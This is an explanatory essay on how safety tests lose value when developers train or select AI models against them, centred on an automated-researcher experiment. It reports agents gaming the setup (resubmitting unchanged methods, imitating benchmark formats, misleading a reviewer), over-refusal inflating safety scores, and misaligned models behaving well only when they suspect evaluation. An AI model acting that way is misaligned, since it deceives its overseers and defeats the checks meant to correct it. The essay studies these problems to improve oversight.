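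MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares training on a misalignment test with using it only for validation, in a case where 10 percent of models are aligned at the start. If the developer adds the test to the training loss, a model that passes probably still has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned. This assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a near neighbor that passes. If the developer saves the test for the end and retries until a model passes, the chance is 50 percent. Retrying helps little if the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, a passing model has a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

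A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also make more models aligned. It writes the result in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training can change every term on the right side of the equation. A training change that makes the test less informative is still worthwhile if it improves the starting odds by more than it weakens the test.

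| What the developer does | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Misaligned share of passing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries independently | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Makes edits that only help models pass | 50% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Makes edits that also align more models | 90% | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Retries independently when alignment is rare | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

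If 60 percent of misaligned models pass, the edits would have to raise the aligned share from 50 to about 86 percent to match independent retries. The developer can't tell from the passes alone whether that has happened. A test can even favor misaligned models. If it gives higher scores to models that confess fewer mistakes, an aligned model that reports small faults may fail while a misaligned one that admits nothing passes.

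According to the reply, it is also doubtful that attempts are ever independent, since the same people usually think of all the recipes. Suppose every recipe depends on one idea, which is equally likely to be good or poor. A good idea produces aligned models 90 percent of the time, and a poor one 10 percent of the time. A model that passes on the first attempt is still misaligned 10 percent of the time. But if three models fail and the fourth passes, the fourth is misaligned 48 percent of the time. The risk is higher because the three failures are evidence that the idea is poor, not because retrying harmed the fourth model. The developer should have looked for another idea.

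Cost also gives developers a reason to edit a model rather than discard it. If a full-size run costs billions of dollars, few companies will throw away one run, let alone several, because of a failed safety test.

### Ten failures and up to 221 methods for each

Anthropic followed its weak-to-strong study with an experiment in which agents improved safety scores directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted the weights to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and code on a forum.

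The evaluator ran three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90, 60 and 40 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 60 percent, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4. A method that closed 90, 90 and 0 percent would score zero, so agents could not score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

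Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | says what it knows to be false under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | helps with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
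| Social bias | lets a person's group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently without knowing | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's false belief | 221 | 26% |

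Several precautions made these scores hard to inflate. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and the model's result on each, but the evaluator never showed them the test examples. Each failure also had a hidden benchmark in a different setting or format. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. All these benchmarks are public, so Claude may have learned something about them in its own training, but that alone is unlikely to explain an improvement on all ten.

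For the final tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each failure and chose the one with the best result on the hidden benchmark. This made the hidden benchmark part of the selection, as they point out, so they needed another test. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behavior and a judge rates the target's worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods improved on the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

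### Whether the highest scorer was the safest

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different ranks on two leaderboards. This is close to a comparison of top scorers with other good candidates, which the studies of ordinary training scores lacked.

| Method | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
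| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower audit numbers mean safer behavior. Up to the middle of the leaderboard, better scores went with much safer behavior. Above the middle, scores kept rising but audit results barely improved, and on deception the winner was no safer than the median method. The difference of 0.3 between those two is well within the noise, so there is no sign that the search went far enough to make the model worse.

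The researchers offer three explanations but have not tested them against each other. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may already have been as safe as half an hour of training could make them, or progress may have been slowing steadily. In any of these cases, a developer who compared the top two methods by benchmark score would learn very little about which was safer.

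In another experiment, the less safe model had the higher score. Chen and colleagues had a language model reject any proposal it did not consider novel enough. For sycophancy, this filter raised the best score from 23 to 34 percent, but the new top-scoring model did worse in the audits and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the score stayed at 41 percent while the audit results improved greatly. These were single runs. Still, a developer relying on the benchmarks would have made the wrong choice about sycophancy and seen no difference on power seeking.

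Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When a team of agents optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0 percent on a second, but widened the gap on a third by 11.9 percent. It also closed 69.4 percent of the gap on the benchmark that normally served as the hidden test. If the researchers had checked only the hidden test, the method would have looked like a general success.

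A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams each optimized a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the three winning methods changed the model's average score on benchmarks they had not optimized by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An earlier agent, A3 (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also did better on its own tests than on an outside one. To repair a safety failure, it starts from a single example, invents related queries, reserves some unusual kinds for testing, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. On the reserved queries, a repaired Qwen model was sycophantic only 5.3 percent of the time. On an outside sycophancy benchmark, which measures something different, the model's rate fell from 68 to 42 percent, far from a complete repair.

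### Models that refuse too much

The easiest way for a model to look safe on many tests is to refuse more requests. In the jailbreak experiment, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1 percent of the gap on one benchmark, HarmBench, compared with 28.6 percent for accepted methods. With the most extreme rejected method, the model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests.

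The same thing happened when agents worked on ten safety problems at once in larger models. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, using Petri's ratings as the score. The best accepted version scored 21.6, and the best rejected version scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had failed the check for over-refusal. On a 72-billion-parameter model, every rejected version that outscored the winner had also failed that check.

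Over-refusal is an edge solution that developers can easily anticipate. A model that refuses nearly everything does give less harmful help, so its safety score is accurate, but nobody wants such a model. Chen and colleagues expected over-refusal, so they could block it with a second measure.

The winners were still very close to the limit. A version passes the check if the lower end of the noise range around its over-refusal rating is at or below a fixed limit. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the lower end of the winner's range was exactly at the limit, 1.024 on a ten-point scale. The larger model's winner passed by 0.001. At these ratings, the models hardly ever refused harmless requests, so the practical harm was negligible. But results this close to the limit are what one would expect when agents improve a score until a rule stops them.

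The check on general ability in the main experiment was much looser. It rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With 200 or 300 questions per test, it could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Fine-tuning often has such side effects, so the agents may not have been exploiting the loose check. A developer would still want to know that a safety fix passed this check while making the model noticeably worse at following instructions.

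### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on at least one of the failures and had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers then implemented each idea and ran the training with three random seeds.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had chosen to work on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on deception on average, while the agents' best methods closed an average of 85 percent over several searches. Model use cost $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting GPUs. The people received $150 an hour.

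This comparison is weak evidence about whether Claude has better ideas than safety researchers. The agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each result, while the people had to submit an idea without ever seeing it run. Some human ideas scored zero because they failed the ability check, a problem an agent could have fixed on its next attempt. The agents' result is also the highest of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

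In a fairer test of the ideas themselves, 30 searches that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

The researchers also tested which parts of the set-up mattered. On sycophancy, the best score was 23.3 percent with the shared forum and 17.1 percent without it. Among searches without internet access, the one with a literature review reached 29.4 percent and the one without a review reached 20.7 percent. But these comparisons used one run per condition, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than these gaps.

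### Papers frozen before the results

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, the reasons for it and the data it would use. The system locked this text before the agent saw any results, so the agent could not invent a better reason afterwards. One language model read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected methods where the two differed in important ways.

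Unlike a recipe and a score, a frozen paper gives a reviewer a prediction to check. A developer with 1,601 papers to read would probably check only those for the few methods it intends to keep.

After the searches, a monitor looked for cheating in the full records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 percent of the attempts. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one group.

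Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The rate is far below the 57 percent that Prasad and colleagues found with planted shortcuts, but their definition was broader and their agents had an easy shortcut. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not do so.

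### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Developers may eventually want one model to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet on a general capability index. The checkpoint had skipped most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method.

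In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

These figures are weaker evidence than the results on small models, where Petri was an independent test because nobody had used its results to choose a method. In this trial, Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65 percent is the best of many attempts on the same audit. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and they caution that the finding does not apply directly to alignment overall. The efficiency comparison is limited in the same way, since production training presumably has to deal with much more than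 these ten failures.

The trial suggests that an agent can quickly find useful safety data for a large model. To learn whether the resulting model is close to the released model in general, a developer would have to compare them on tests that neither was selected on. The developer would also have to check whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning, which the researchers did not test.

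Chen and colleagues expect this approach to work less well on harder cases. Agents cannot optimize against a failure that has no benchmark, perhaps because it is new or very rare. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so an agent could test only a few ideas instead of the hundreds it tests now. Capabilities are easier to measure, so they might then improve faster than safety.

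### How developers use safety tests during training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

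Turning failures into tests is sensible, but if a developer then improves the model against those tests, a pass mainly shows that the developer has fixed the failures it knew about. The original discovery was informative because it came from a source that no one had been optimizing.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticizes this practice in a discussion of a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. According to nostalgebraist, the card describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and using the results to guide the training until most of them pass. A checkpoint released after this process is bound to pass, even if its good behavior is brittle. The rule that training stops when enough tests pass is nostalgebraist's inference and is not in the card. If the inference is right, the process is much more like editing one model until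 it passes than like training new models until one passes.

Developers recognize the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a separate section on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting". Anthropic also assessed the model's alignment before deploying it internally, when the result could still affect who was allowed to use it.

In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs and evaluations. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly recommends using good tests on runs that the developer will throw away. Such tests can show which training ideas are bad without becoming a target for the final model, but they work less well for failures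 that appear only in large models.

Selecting models on safety scores becomes more dangerous if some models can recognize a test. A misaligned model will pass if it behaves well whenever it suspects it is being evaluated, and a developer choosing by score will prefer it to an equally misaligned model that does not notice the test. Anthropic treats this as a practical concern. Its Mythos report has a section on evaluation awareness, and an earlier system card has one on a model's suspicion of being evaluated in training environments.

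Chen and colleagues added a check for this in their experiments on larger models. The judge rated how clearly a model showed that it knew it was being tested, and the researchers rejected versions that showed this more clearly than the untrained model. The rating depends on what the model writes, so a model that recognized the test without saying so would pass both the safety test and the check.

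thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on that model's system card, argues that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all the evaluations if it arrived at them during training without detection. The commentary cites a test with a model organism, a model that researchers make misaligned on purpose, as confirmation. It nonetheless accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos itself, so the worry is mainly about more capable successors.

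One partial remedy is to keep some safety tests out of the search. But once a model fails a reserved test and the developer edits the model in response, the developer needs a new test, and good safety tests are slow to build.

Outsiders who see only the released model cannot tell whether it passed its safety tests on the first attempt or after 50 rounds of edits. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* therefore proposes that independent assessors examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Assessors could then investigate whether, after a failed test, the developer looked for the cause or changed the model until it passed.
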